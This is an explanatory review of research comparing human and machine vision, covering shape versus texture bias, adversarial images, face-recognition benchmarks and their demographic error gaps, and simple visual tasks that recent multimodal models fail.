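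*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers argue that a forced choice between two cues doesn't show how much a network depends on either. They instead removed information about shape, texture or colour from pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. They concluded that networks trained on ImageNet rely mostly on local shape.

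The two views are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Wrinkled skin consists of short curved lines, and Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a texture may contain small shapes when viewed closely enough. The results of all three studies are consistent with a network that uses small details and largely ignores their arrangement. The disagreement is mainly about whether to call those details texture.

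Another weakness of the shape bias is that it leaves out every picture for which the observer names neither cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, tested five top-performing networks on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. When the pictures showed only an object's outer contour, without shading, the networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. This gives a shape bias of about 56%, a slight preference for shape by the usual measure, but it excludes the nearly 40% of trials in which the networks named neither cue.

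People in the same study named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Their task differed from the networks', because the researchers told people which cue to name but took the networks' answers from the probabilities assigned to each cue. The researchers argue that this difference can't explain why people recognised shapes better, because people's 87% for shape alone is higher than the networks' total for both cues.

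*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also argues against forcing a choice between shape and texture, and proposes an absolute test. The test uses pairs of pictures made from the same patches, arranged to show two different objects. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, so it can't pass just by detecting which patches are present. Of the 86 models tested, transformers (a newer design than convolutional networks) trained without labels or with captions did best. This is good evidence that some recent models use the arrangement of parts.

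### Distorted photographs and a single glance

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* reported on the cat with elephant skin soon after Geirhos and colleagues presented it. The article noted that networks could sometimes beat people at recognising a cat under fixed conditions, but that slightly noisy or grainy pictures could make them fail completely. Within about two years, the best models no longer failed in this way.

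Geirhos and colleagues reported the change in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, which included sketches, silhouettes, pictures with conflicting cues, and photographs with noise, blur or reduced contrast. They also tested a wide range of models on the same pictures, and the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. The leading models had generally trained on many more pictures than ImageNet's 1.3 million. CLIP, one of the strongest, had trained on 400 million pictures and their captions.

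The human baseline in these experiments measures recognition after a brief glimpse. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* explains that people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a high-contrast noise pattern, and had to answer quickly. The researchers wanted to isolate the fast first stage of recognition, because most networks also process a picture in a single pass.

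Brief viewing makes the comparison fair for the stage of vision it tests, but limits what we can conclude about people in general. In the viewing-time experiments of Mayo and colleagues, some photographs that people could not recognise in a quarter of a second were easy to recognise in ten seconds. A model that matches people at 200 milliseconds may still do much worse than someone who has longer to look at a blurred photograph.

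### Whether people and models fail on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is how far two observers succeed and fail on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They calculated it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two observers agree when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For two observers who are each right 90% of the time, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90% of pictures, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

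Most of a 90% agreement between these two observers would happen by chance. The table shows how kappa changes for them on 1,000 pictures when each gets 100 wrong.

| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

Kappa is hard to interpret when the accuracies are far apart. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time and a model 60%. Even if the model fails on every picture the person gets wrong, they agree on only 65% of the pictures. Chance alone would produce 59% agreement, so kappa can't exceed about 0.15. A low kappa for a weak model may therefore reflect little more than its low accuracy.

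In the 2021 study this mattered less for the best models, because their accuracy was close to people's, but they still made different errors from people. Most models tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, even when they had been trained in very different ways. In many cases, models trained on ten to a thousand times more data made errors more like people's.

If a model and a person are equally accurate but fail on different pictures, each can catch some of the other's mistakes in tasks such as checking photographs. A second model would catch fewer of the first model's mistakes than a person would. Because models and people fail on different pictures, the models' high accuracy on distorted pictures is weak evidence that they recognise objects the way people do.

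### Silhouettes filled with small crosses

Kato, He and colleagues at New York University reported a similar comparison in *iScience* in 2026. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report on the study by the German news agency dpa-AFX, they tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on manipulated versions of 240 pictures in 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface, such as fur, with no visible outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept the details inside the object but destroyed its overall outline.

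None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. They did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Models trained on pictures together with text were clearly closer to people overall than ordinary image networks, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it in isolation.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the models failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) also reported that the models labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. These labels reasonably describe the pattern of crosses but not the shape it filled.

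The study is useful because it tests a wide range of models on whole silhouettes, surfaces and outlines separately. The news reports give no accuracy figures, so they don't show how far behind the networks were. They also don't name the models, and the result may not hold for the large multimodal models of late 2026. He told reporters that current image recognition models were much less human-like than people often assume. That is a fair conclusion about how the tested models recognise things, but not about how often they fail on ordinary photographs.

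Researchers disagree about whether more training data will remove the difference. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, notes that networks trained on much larger datasets have begun to show a more human-like shape bias. It adds that networks still struggle with silhouettes, and even more with line drawings unless they have trained on them, whereas people can recognize line drawings without such training.

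*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 50 people and 1,038 networks on highly fragmented black-and-white pictures of objects such as bananas and shovels. To recognise the object, an observer has to join the fragments into an outline. The group had reported in 2025 that people did well even with few fragments, while most of the models were barely better than chance. Only models trained on about five billion pictures approached human accuracy.

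In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that convolutional networks that process a picture in one forward pass favour texture because of their design, and that more data or altered training pictures will not change this. He thinks recognising whole shapes will take new designs that relate distant parts of a picture to each other. This is a position paper by a researcher at the AI chip company BrainChip, and he describes the wider question of shape or texture as unresolved. The results with very large training sets are evidence against a strict limit on all networks, but many of those models are transformers, which his argument does not cover.

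### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Researchers compute adversarial images to fool a particular network, whereas they made the silhouettes and crosses without any particular network in mind. One main kind of adversarial image is a photograph changed so slightly that people hardly notice, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. The other, called a fooling image, is an abstract pattern or noise that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Nguyen and colleagues, who made many of the fooling images used in later experiments, described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but had not tested this on people.

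In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people published adversarial images and asked them to choose between the label a network had given each image and one or more other labels. In one version, people had to pick from 48 labels. About nine in ten participants chose the network's label more often than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuition is a better guide to machines' mistakes than researchers had thought.

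Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They objected to counting participants, because the count hides how often each one agreed with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one.

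This was easy to achieve, even by guessing. A blind guesser has a 36.4% chance of no matches, a 37.2% chance of exactly one, and a 26.4% chance of two or more. Adding half of 37.2% to 26.4% gives 45%, so 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing if they had all guessed blindly. The actual figure was about 90%, far above chance. But none of the 335 participants in the two versions of this experiment agreed with the network on even half of the images.

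Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which people chose the network's label. The last column of the table shows their figures after the chance correction used in kappa, so 0% means agreement no better than guessing and 100% means perfect agreement.

| Images | Labels to choose from | Average agreement | Chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random second label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
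| Fooling images, network's two most likely labels | 2 | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Fooling images, all labels at once | 48 | about 10% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Slightly altered photographs | 2 | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

People did better than chance in every experiment, but their agreement with the network was modest, and much weaker when they had more labels to choose from. In the experiment with 48 labels, agreement also varied widely between images. One fooling image looked like a chain-link fence, and most people called it that. Another had rows of rectangles, which suggested a computer keyboard. But on 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. For at least three quarters of the images, people's most common choice was not the network's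 label.

### Five new experiments, and the reviewers' objection

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from simple features such as colour. One fooling image contains a glowing orange curve, and the network classified it as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. If the other labels are random, a person can pick "volcano" because nothing else on the list is orange. The researchers gave one group of 100 people a choice of "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have such a curve, and chose labels for nine other images in the same way. This group's agreement with the network was 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement was 49.8% in another group of 100, who saw the same ten images with randomly chosen labels.

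In their next experiment, Dujmović and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed the images. Nguyen and colleagues had generated five fooling images for each category, and the network recognised all of them as that category. Dujmović and colleagues used people's judgements in a preliminary study to find the best and worst example of each of ten categories. People agreed with the network far more often than chance on the best examples and less often than chance on the worst. Depending on whether they used only the best or only the worst examples, researchers would have concluded that people and networks see these images in similar ways or that they have nothing in common.

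The remaining three experiments used other kinds of image. People's agreement with the networks fell to chance for one kind of fooling image made for a network that classifies handwritten digits, and for newly generated images that fooled networks trained on ImageNet. In the last experiment, the team chose images that several networks confidently labelled the same way, but people still seldom agreed with the networks. The team concluded that people and these networks recognise objects in dramatically different ways.

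*eLife* published the reviewers' comments on Dujmović and colleagues' paper. Firestone was one of the reviewers, and in a long set of comments that are evidently his, he argues that the paper misrepresented what he and Zhou had claimed. He and Zhou had set out to refute the statement that the images are totally unrecognisable. He compares this statement to the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most lose only a little. Average agreement above chance likewise refutes the statement about the images, so in his view the new analysis supported the original conclusion. He also says Nguyen had accepted that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

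The reviewers also asked what low agreement between people and a network proves. A second network, trained on different pictures, might not recognise the first one's adversarial images either. If two networks of the same design agreed only at chance level, chance-level agreement between people and a network would not show that human vision works differently. The reviewers therefore asked for a comparison between networks as well as between networks and people.

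The published paper answers some of this. The manuscript had called the original analysis "statistically unsound", while the final version describes it as a reasonable way to test whether people agree with a network more than chance would predict, and objects only to its use as a measure of how strong the agreement is. The reviewers had seen only four new experiments. The fifth, which uses images that fool several networks, addresses their question about other networks. It shows that at least some adversarial images contain something that several networks detect but most people don't see. It can't show how often networks agree on adversarial images in general, because the team kept only images on which the networks agreed.

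Zhou and Firestone were right that people can see something of the network's label in these images, but their data don't support the stronger idea that people and networks see the images alike. In the hardest version of their test, people matched the network on about five of 48 images, and some of those images simply look like the labeled object.

### Images on which models disagree

The choice of test images can exaggerate the similarities between people and machines as easily as the differences, so a fair comparison needs a selection rule that favours neither. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed one in *Controversial stimuli* (2020). They wanted to know which of several networks best predicts what people see, which is hard to tell from ordinary test images because good networks mostly give the same, correct answer. They therefore synthesised images on which two networks disagree as strongly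 as possible, such as one that the first network classifies with high confidence as a 3 and the second as a 7.

At least one of the two networks must therefore disagree with any person who looks at the image. The person may agree with either network's label or may see no digit at all, which counts against both. The team made such images for many pairs of networks, so no single network selected the whole set. This avoids the problem with ImageNet-A, where the network used for selection is bound to score worst, and it avoids hand-picking images that happen to look right to people.

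The team used two simple tasks, recognising handwritten digits and objects in very small colour photographs. People viewed hundreds of synthetic and natural images and judged how likely each category was to be present. The networks that best predicted these judgements had learned what images of each category look like as a whole, not only how to tell the categories apart. For digits, the best network recognised an image by trying to reconstruct it as each digit in turn. Such a network can rate an image as a poor example of every digit, whereas a network trained only to separate digits may still label it as one with high confidence.

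None of the networks fully explained what people saw. The networks and pictures were small by later standards, so the ranking may not apply to current models. The method compares how well models predict human judgement. It would have to be repeated with newer models to show whether these, which are more accurate on distorted photographs, also respond to controversial images more as people do.

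## Face recognition: whose faces were in the test set

Face recognition includes verification, which is deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and identification, which is searching a collection of named faces for the person in a new photograph. The best-known claims that machines match or beat people at face recognition concern verification on one benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). By 2015 the best system made fewer errors on LFW than people did. But most of the faces in LFW belonged to well-known men photographed in good light, and most of its pairs of different people did not look much alike. Researchers have since tested systems on harder pairs and reported errors separately by skin type and sex, and the results have been less even.

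### How the test was built

For *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007), Huang, Ramesh and colleagues started with news photographs that researchers at Berkeley had collected from the web. They ran a standard face detector on the photographs and deleted its false alarms and duplicate pictures. They kept a face only if they could name the person from the caption or general knowledge. This left 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear more than once.

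The test has 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half show the same person twice and half show two different people, so a system that guesses gets 50% right. Researchers divide the pairs into ten groups, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested on every group. Nobody appears in both the training and the test pairs.

LFW's makers threw out faces that the detector could not find, and it worked best on faces turned towards the camera. In a survey also called *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues (2016) note that most LFW faces are within 20 degrees of frontal. The selection was the reverse of that behind ImageNet-A, whose makers threw out the photographs that a network could recognise.

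About 75% of the people in LFW are male, and most are celebrities photographed by professionals, according to the team behind DeepFace, a system described below. LFW's creators later noted on the project's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, that the collection has very few children, no babies and very few people over 80, and that many ethnicities are barely represented or missing. They wrote that they had published LFW to help research, not to vet commercial systems before deployment.

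### What the human baseline measured

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, measured how well people do on LFW. For each of the 6,000 pairs, ten Mechanical Turk workers rated how confident they were that both photographs showed the same person, and the team averaged their ratings. It ran the test with the original photographs, with everything but the face blacked out, and with only the face blacked out.

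| What people saw | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 99.20% | 48 |
| Face only | 97.53% | 148 |
| Surroundings only | 94.27% | 344 |

People could therefore match most pairs without seeing a face. They could still see hair, clothing and the setting, such as a sports ground or a press conference, and some photographs of the same person had the same background. The 99.20% measures how well people match news photographs using all these clues as well as the face. The 97.53% is a better baseline for comparing faces, although some of the cropped pictures still showed parts of the hair, ears and neck. Kumar and colleagues advised against letting algorithms use anything outside the face, since it could raise their scores in ways that would not carry over to real use.

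Even the lower figure is probably too high for one person comparing two strangers. Learned-Miller and colleagues point out that the workers had an unfair advantage because they had seen many of these celebrities before, while the rules barred systems from training on anyone in the test. The baseline also describes a group, and averaging ten answers removes individual mistakes, as *MegaFace* (2015) notes. If ten people each judged 80% of pairs correctly, made independent errors and decided by majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, the group would be right 98% of the time. The gain on LFW was probably smaller because real people often make the same mistakes.

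### The claims of 2014 and 2015

In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) reported an accuracy of 97.35%, which they described as "closely approaching human-level performance". They had trained their system on 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people.

1. Find points such as the corners of the eyes, fit a three-dimensional model of a head to them, and use it to turn the face towards the viewer.
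2. Run the turned face through a neural network, which produces a list of numbers describing it.
3. Compare the lists for the two photographs. If they are similar enough, answer that the photographs show the same person.

The first step, alignment, mattered a lot. The system reached only 87.9% with the detector's unaligned crop and 94.3% with two-dimensional alignment alone. A single network with the full procedure scored 95.92% without training on LFW and 97.00% after training on LFW pairs. The 97.35% came from combining several networks.

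DeepFace scored 0.18 percentage points lower than people who saw only the face, a difference of about 11 pairs out of 6,000. That gap is smaller than the standard error of DeepFace's score, 0.25 points. But DeepFace made more than three times as many errors as people who saw the original photographs. Its accuracy was also lower, at 91.4%, on a collection of YouTube videos. Taigman and colleagues say that video frames are generally of lower quality than photographs, mainly because of motion blur and distance from the camera.

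A month or so later, Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, reported 98.52% with a statistical method that learned from LFW and several other collections of faces. This exceeded the 97.53% that people scored on cropped faces, which is the "human-level" figure in the title, but not the 99.20% they scored on whole photographs. Lu and Tang cite earlier studies in which algorithms had already beaten people at comparing frontal faces with neutral expressions and controlled lighting. They presented their result as new because LFW's photographs vary in many ways at once.

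In 2015 Google's FaceNet passed the higher human score too, with an accuracy of 99.63%. It got 22 of the 6,000 pairs wrong, but according to Learned-Miller and colleagues, the answer key was wrong on five of these. People had made about 48 errors with the original photographs. LFW could then hardly be used to measure further progress, since even a perfect system would score only about 99.9%.

### Lookalikes and large databases

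LFW's makers paired different people at random, so the two people often differ in age, sex or hair colour. Another team described almost all of these pairs as quite easy to tell apart. An impostor who borrows a passport, however, will try to find one with a similar face. The team therefore made a version called Fine-grained LFW, in which online workers helped replace the random pairs with 3,000 pairs of people who look alike.

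LFW is also too small to measure the low error rates required for searches. If a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 pairs of different people, we can be 95% confident only that its false match rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a search for one face among a million strangers would return about 1,000 wrong matches.

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2016), in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, asked whether the results on LFW meant face recognition was solved, and pointed out that algorithms had not helped police find the suspect in the Boston marathon bombing. Her team's benchmark tests identification among a million faces. In the earlier *MegaFace* paper, which collected human judgements on about four million pairs, people still seemed to do better when a system was allowed very few false matches.

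Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) reported 99.5% accuracy on LFW for their system but found a clear gap between machines and people in a real security setting. Current systems are far more accurate, but these older comparisons show that a system could beat the human score on LFW while people still did better at a related task.

Few other collections have a human baseline. Blanton (2016) tested people and algorithms on IJB-A, which includes extreme angles and partly hidden faces because its images were not filtered with a face detector. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) reports no known study of human accuracy on any large benchmark other than LFW.

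### Gender Shades

An average error rate can also hide large differences between the people in a test set. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru measured these differences in commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Their error rates are for gender classification, so they don't show how often a system mistakes one person for another.

They built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and together covered a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist helped classify each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They used the same method on two existing test sets and found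 that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience, a collection used to test gender classification, had lighter skin.

The software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. The differences remained when the researchers considered only the South African portraits, so variation in photography between countries can't fully explain them.

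IBM's results show how much the make-up of the test set matters.

| Group | IBM's error rate | Share of Pilot Parliaments | Share of IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 21.3% | 4.4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 30.3% | 59.4% |

IBM's overall error on the parliamentarians was 12.1%. If its error for each group stayed the same, a test set with IJB-A's proportions would give an overall error of about 5%. The software would be no better, but its errors on darker-skinned women would count about a fifth as much.

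Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve its software. IBM announced a new version and reported an error of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own test. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' newer software on the original portraits. The error for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, did worse, with errors of 31.4% and 22.5%. Amazon objected that the audit had used an outdated version and that gender classification is different from face recognition. The second objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the finding about gender classification.

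The training data is probably part of the cause. *FairFace* (2019) describes a collection of Flickr photographs balanced by race, sex and age. A model trained on it to classify these attributes was more accurate on new collections than models trained on earlier collections, and its accuracy was similar across race and gender groups.

### One threshold for everyone

Verification can produce unequal errors through a different mechanism. The system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Developers usually set one threshold for everybody. If photographs of two different people tend to get higher scores in one group than in another, the system will make more false matches in the first group.

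Even a small difference in scores between groups can have a large effect on false match rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers in group A follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false match rate of 0.1%. If the curve for group B has the same shape but a mean of 0.5, its false match rate at this threshold is about 0.48%, nearly five times as high. The system would still reject more than 99.5% of the pairs of strangers in each group, so overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem.

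Robinson (2020), in *Face Recognition Too Bias or Not Too Bias*, found that scores differed between subgroups on a collection balanced by subgroup. Setting a separate threshold for each subgroup made performance more even. In practice, an operator has to know which subgroup a person belongs to or rely on software that may guess wrong.

### Examiners, students and algorithms

LFW's human baseline came from online workers, not from the people courts and police rely on to compare faces. Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested professionals in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018). They used 20 pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult for both people and algorithms. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Participants rated each pair from +3 (certain it was the same person) to −3 (certain it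 was not).

The researchers scored each participant by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of the groups tested was super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces.

| Who compared the faces | AUC (median for people) |
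|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Forensic face reviewers, who do quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years, algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. The test allows only 96 possible comparisons between a same-person and a different-person pair, so the gap between the examiners' 0.93 and the best algorithm's 0.96 amounts to about three comparisons, and it is safest to call them equal. The gap between the best algorithm and the students is much too large for the small number of comparisons to matter. The examiners also had three months to finish and could use their usual tools, so they worked in much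 better conditions than a border guard with a queue.

The best results came from combining a person with a machine. When the researchers averaged an examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's rescaled scores, the median AUC rose to 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. Like people and image classifiers, which fail on different pictures, the examiner and the algorithm could correct some of each other's mistakes.

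The gain depends on the person judging the pair independently of the algorithm. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* cites experiments by Fysh and Bindemann in which people saw an answer labelled on the screen. Participants were more accurate when the label was correct and made more errors when it was misleading. An officer who sees the algorithm's answer first may therefore catch fewer of its mistakes than the averaged scores suggest.

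### Government tests on millions of faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests on photographs that developers can't download, so nobody can tune a system to them. Its 2019 report on demographic effects, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, covered nearly 200 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people.

The report distinguishes false negatives, where the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, from false positives, where it matches photographs of two different people. False negative rates often differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. For many algorithms, false positive rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also usually higher for women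 than for men. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter too. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

These ratios describe software from 2019 or earlier. NIST has kept testing new algorithms, many of them much more accurate, so the old figures are not a sound basis for judging a product sold in 2026. A very accurate algorithm can still have a tenfold difference in error rates, such as one false match in a million for one group and one in 100,000 for another. Such a difference matters little when a phone checks its owner's face, but much more when police search a database of millions.

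Machines are plainly better than untrained people at comparing strangers' faces in clear, roughly frontal photographs, and no person could search millions of faces. The evidence that machines beat trained examiners is weaker, because the best algorithm of 2017 only about equalled them. The evidence is also weaker for poor surveillance pictures and for familiar faces, since none of these human comparisons separately tested how well people recognise friends and relatives.

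## Everyday visual tasks that current multimodal models fail

Since late 2025, several research groups have collected simple questions about pictures that people answer easily and multimodal models often get wrong. The models have particular trouble with counting, following lines, judging sizes and directions, and understanding what is happening in a scene. On two such tests from 2026, people got more than 93% of the questions right, while the best model got about half right. These tests favor people, however, because their makers kept only questions on which people agree, and one team also removed questions that models already answered correctly. Scores have also risen quickly, though unevenly, with newer models.

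### BabyVision: questions from children's textbooks

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 92.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, a test of 11,500 college-level questions with pictures. The same model scored 49.7% on the paper's own test of 388 much simpler questions. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%.

The test has 22 kinds of task in four groups. The table gives the share of correct answers for the adults and the two best models.

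| Skill group | Example task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | Find the shadow that belongs to an object | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Visual tracking | Find the way through a maze | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
| Spatial perception | Count stacked blocks, including hidden ones | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Visual pattern recognition | Continue a pattern of rotated shapes | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |

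Other models scored much lower, with Grok 4 at 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 14.2%. No model got more than 20.5% of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them. All these models date from late 2025 or earlier and now have successors.

Chen and colleagues took their tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example pictures and searched the web for similar ones, which gave them about 4,000 candidates. They threw out pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a step-by-step solution for each remaining picture, and two experts had to agree that the answer was clear. The procedure they describe has no step that removes questions models can solve, so the low scores are more informative than scores on ImageNet-A, although the team chose the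 kinds of task.

The comparison with children is weaker than the one with adults. Chen and colleagues tested 20 children each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, but used only 20 of the questions so that the children could finish within a 45-minute lesson. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old and scored about 20 percentage points below the average six-year-old. Most other models scored below the three-year-olds. A gap of 20 points is only four questions, so a different selection of questions could have raised or lowered the model's estimated age equivalent by a year or more. All the children also came from a single school population.

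*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test with more questions but fewer children. Its 500 multiple-choice questions cover ten tasks, such as reading a clock, finding a hidden figure and fitting a piece into a jigsaw. GPT-5, the best of 20 models, averaged 67.3 out of 100, while three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3. Three children are too few to establish what is normal at that age, but their scores show that a young child can do these tasks.

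### Following a line through its crossings

One BabyVision picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core. A winding line leads from each object to one of three coloured bins, and the lines cross. The task is to say which bin each object goes into.

To answer it, a person follows the cup's line with a finger or by eye, going straight on at every crossing, to the blue bin. The newspaper's line ends at the yellow bin and the apple core's at the green one. Gemini 3 Pro matched the cup to the green bin and the apple core to the blue one. In its written reasoning, it described the cup's line as curving down the left side, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin. It also described a path from the apple core to the blue bin, then assigned the newspaper to the remaining bin. It had evidently switched lines at a crossing, which swapped the bins for the cup and the apple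 core.

A model can score low on such a task even if it takes the correct branch at most crossings, because small errors add up. Suppose it is right at 95% of crossings and each line has ten of them. It will follow a whole line correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Matching three objects with three bins requires following at least two lines, and the model will get both right about 36% of the time.

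Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they put the picture into words. A direction such as "left, then down" doesn't specify which of two lines to follow after a crossing. If words were the main obstacle, models that draw their answers should do better. The team adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best of three generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved any of the mazes or connected any pair of objects correctly. This result gives the explanation little support, but it doesn't refute it, because the generators were different models and were scored differently.

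Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause. The image encoders in most multimodal models cut a picture into small square patches, which breaks up continuous lines. In their test, GPT-5 scored 48 on tasks involving tracking, its lowest score for any of six skills, and 82 on tasks involving visual memory. This result fits their explanation, but also the simpler one that errors add up along a line.

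### Familiar things with one detail changed

Two earlier papers reported failures on simple pictures. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on plain geometric drawings, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg. Models often answered with the usual number of legs. Knowing that cats have four legs is a shortcut, because it gives the right answer for almost every photograph of a cat without any counting.

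The models tested in those papers are out of date, but newer ones still make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues included animals and hands with the wrong number of parts in KidVis, and models often gave the anatomically normal answer, such as four legs for a five-legged cat.

One example in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) shows a comic-style bubble containing the letters "cirto", and the task is to read the text. The bubble has the jagged outline that usually represents a shout, and the Spanish word for a shout is "grito". GPT-6 Astra, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and ByteDance's Seed-Evolving each answered "grito" on all three attempts.

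Su and colleagues say that such examples don't show how common the error is. How much the error matters depends on the use. A model that silently corrects a misspelling will hardly bother someone who photographs a menu in a foreign language, but it will give the wrong result to someone who asks it to proofread a poster.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense: what a picture implies

BabyVision's questions are about what a picture shows. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks about things people infer from a picture or a short video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stops running after a bus. One picture shows a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. The expected answer is that someone has to turn it over, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed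 power and a program to turn its wheels.

Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, each with a reference answer and a list of the points an answer must contain. Over three rounds, reviewers rejected questions if a sharper view of part of the picture would settle them, if they required special knowledge, or if people did not all agree on the answer. The first round left 1,164 questions, the second 559 and the third 522, or 15% of the original set. Of these 522, 288 are about images and 234 about videos.

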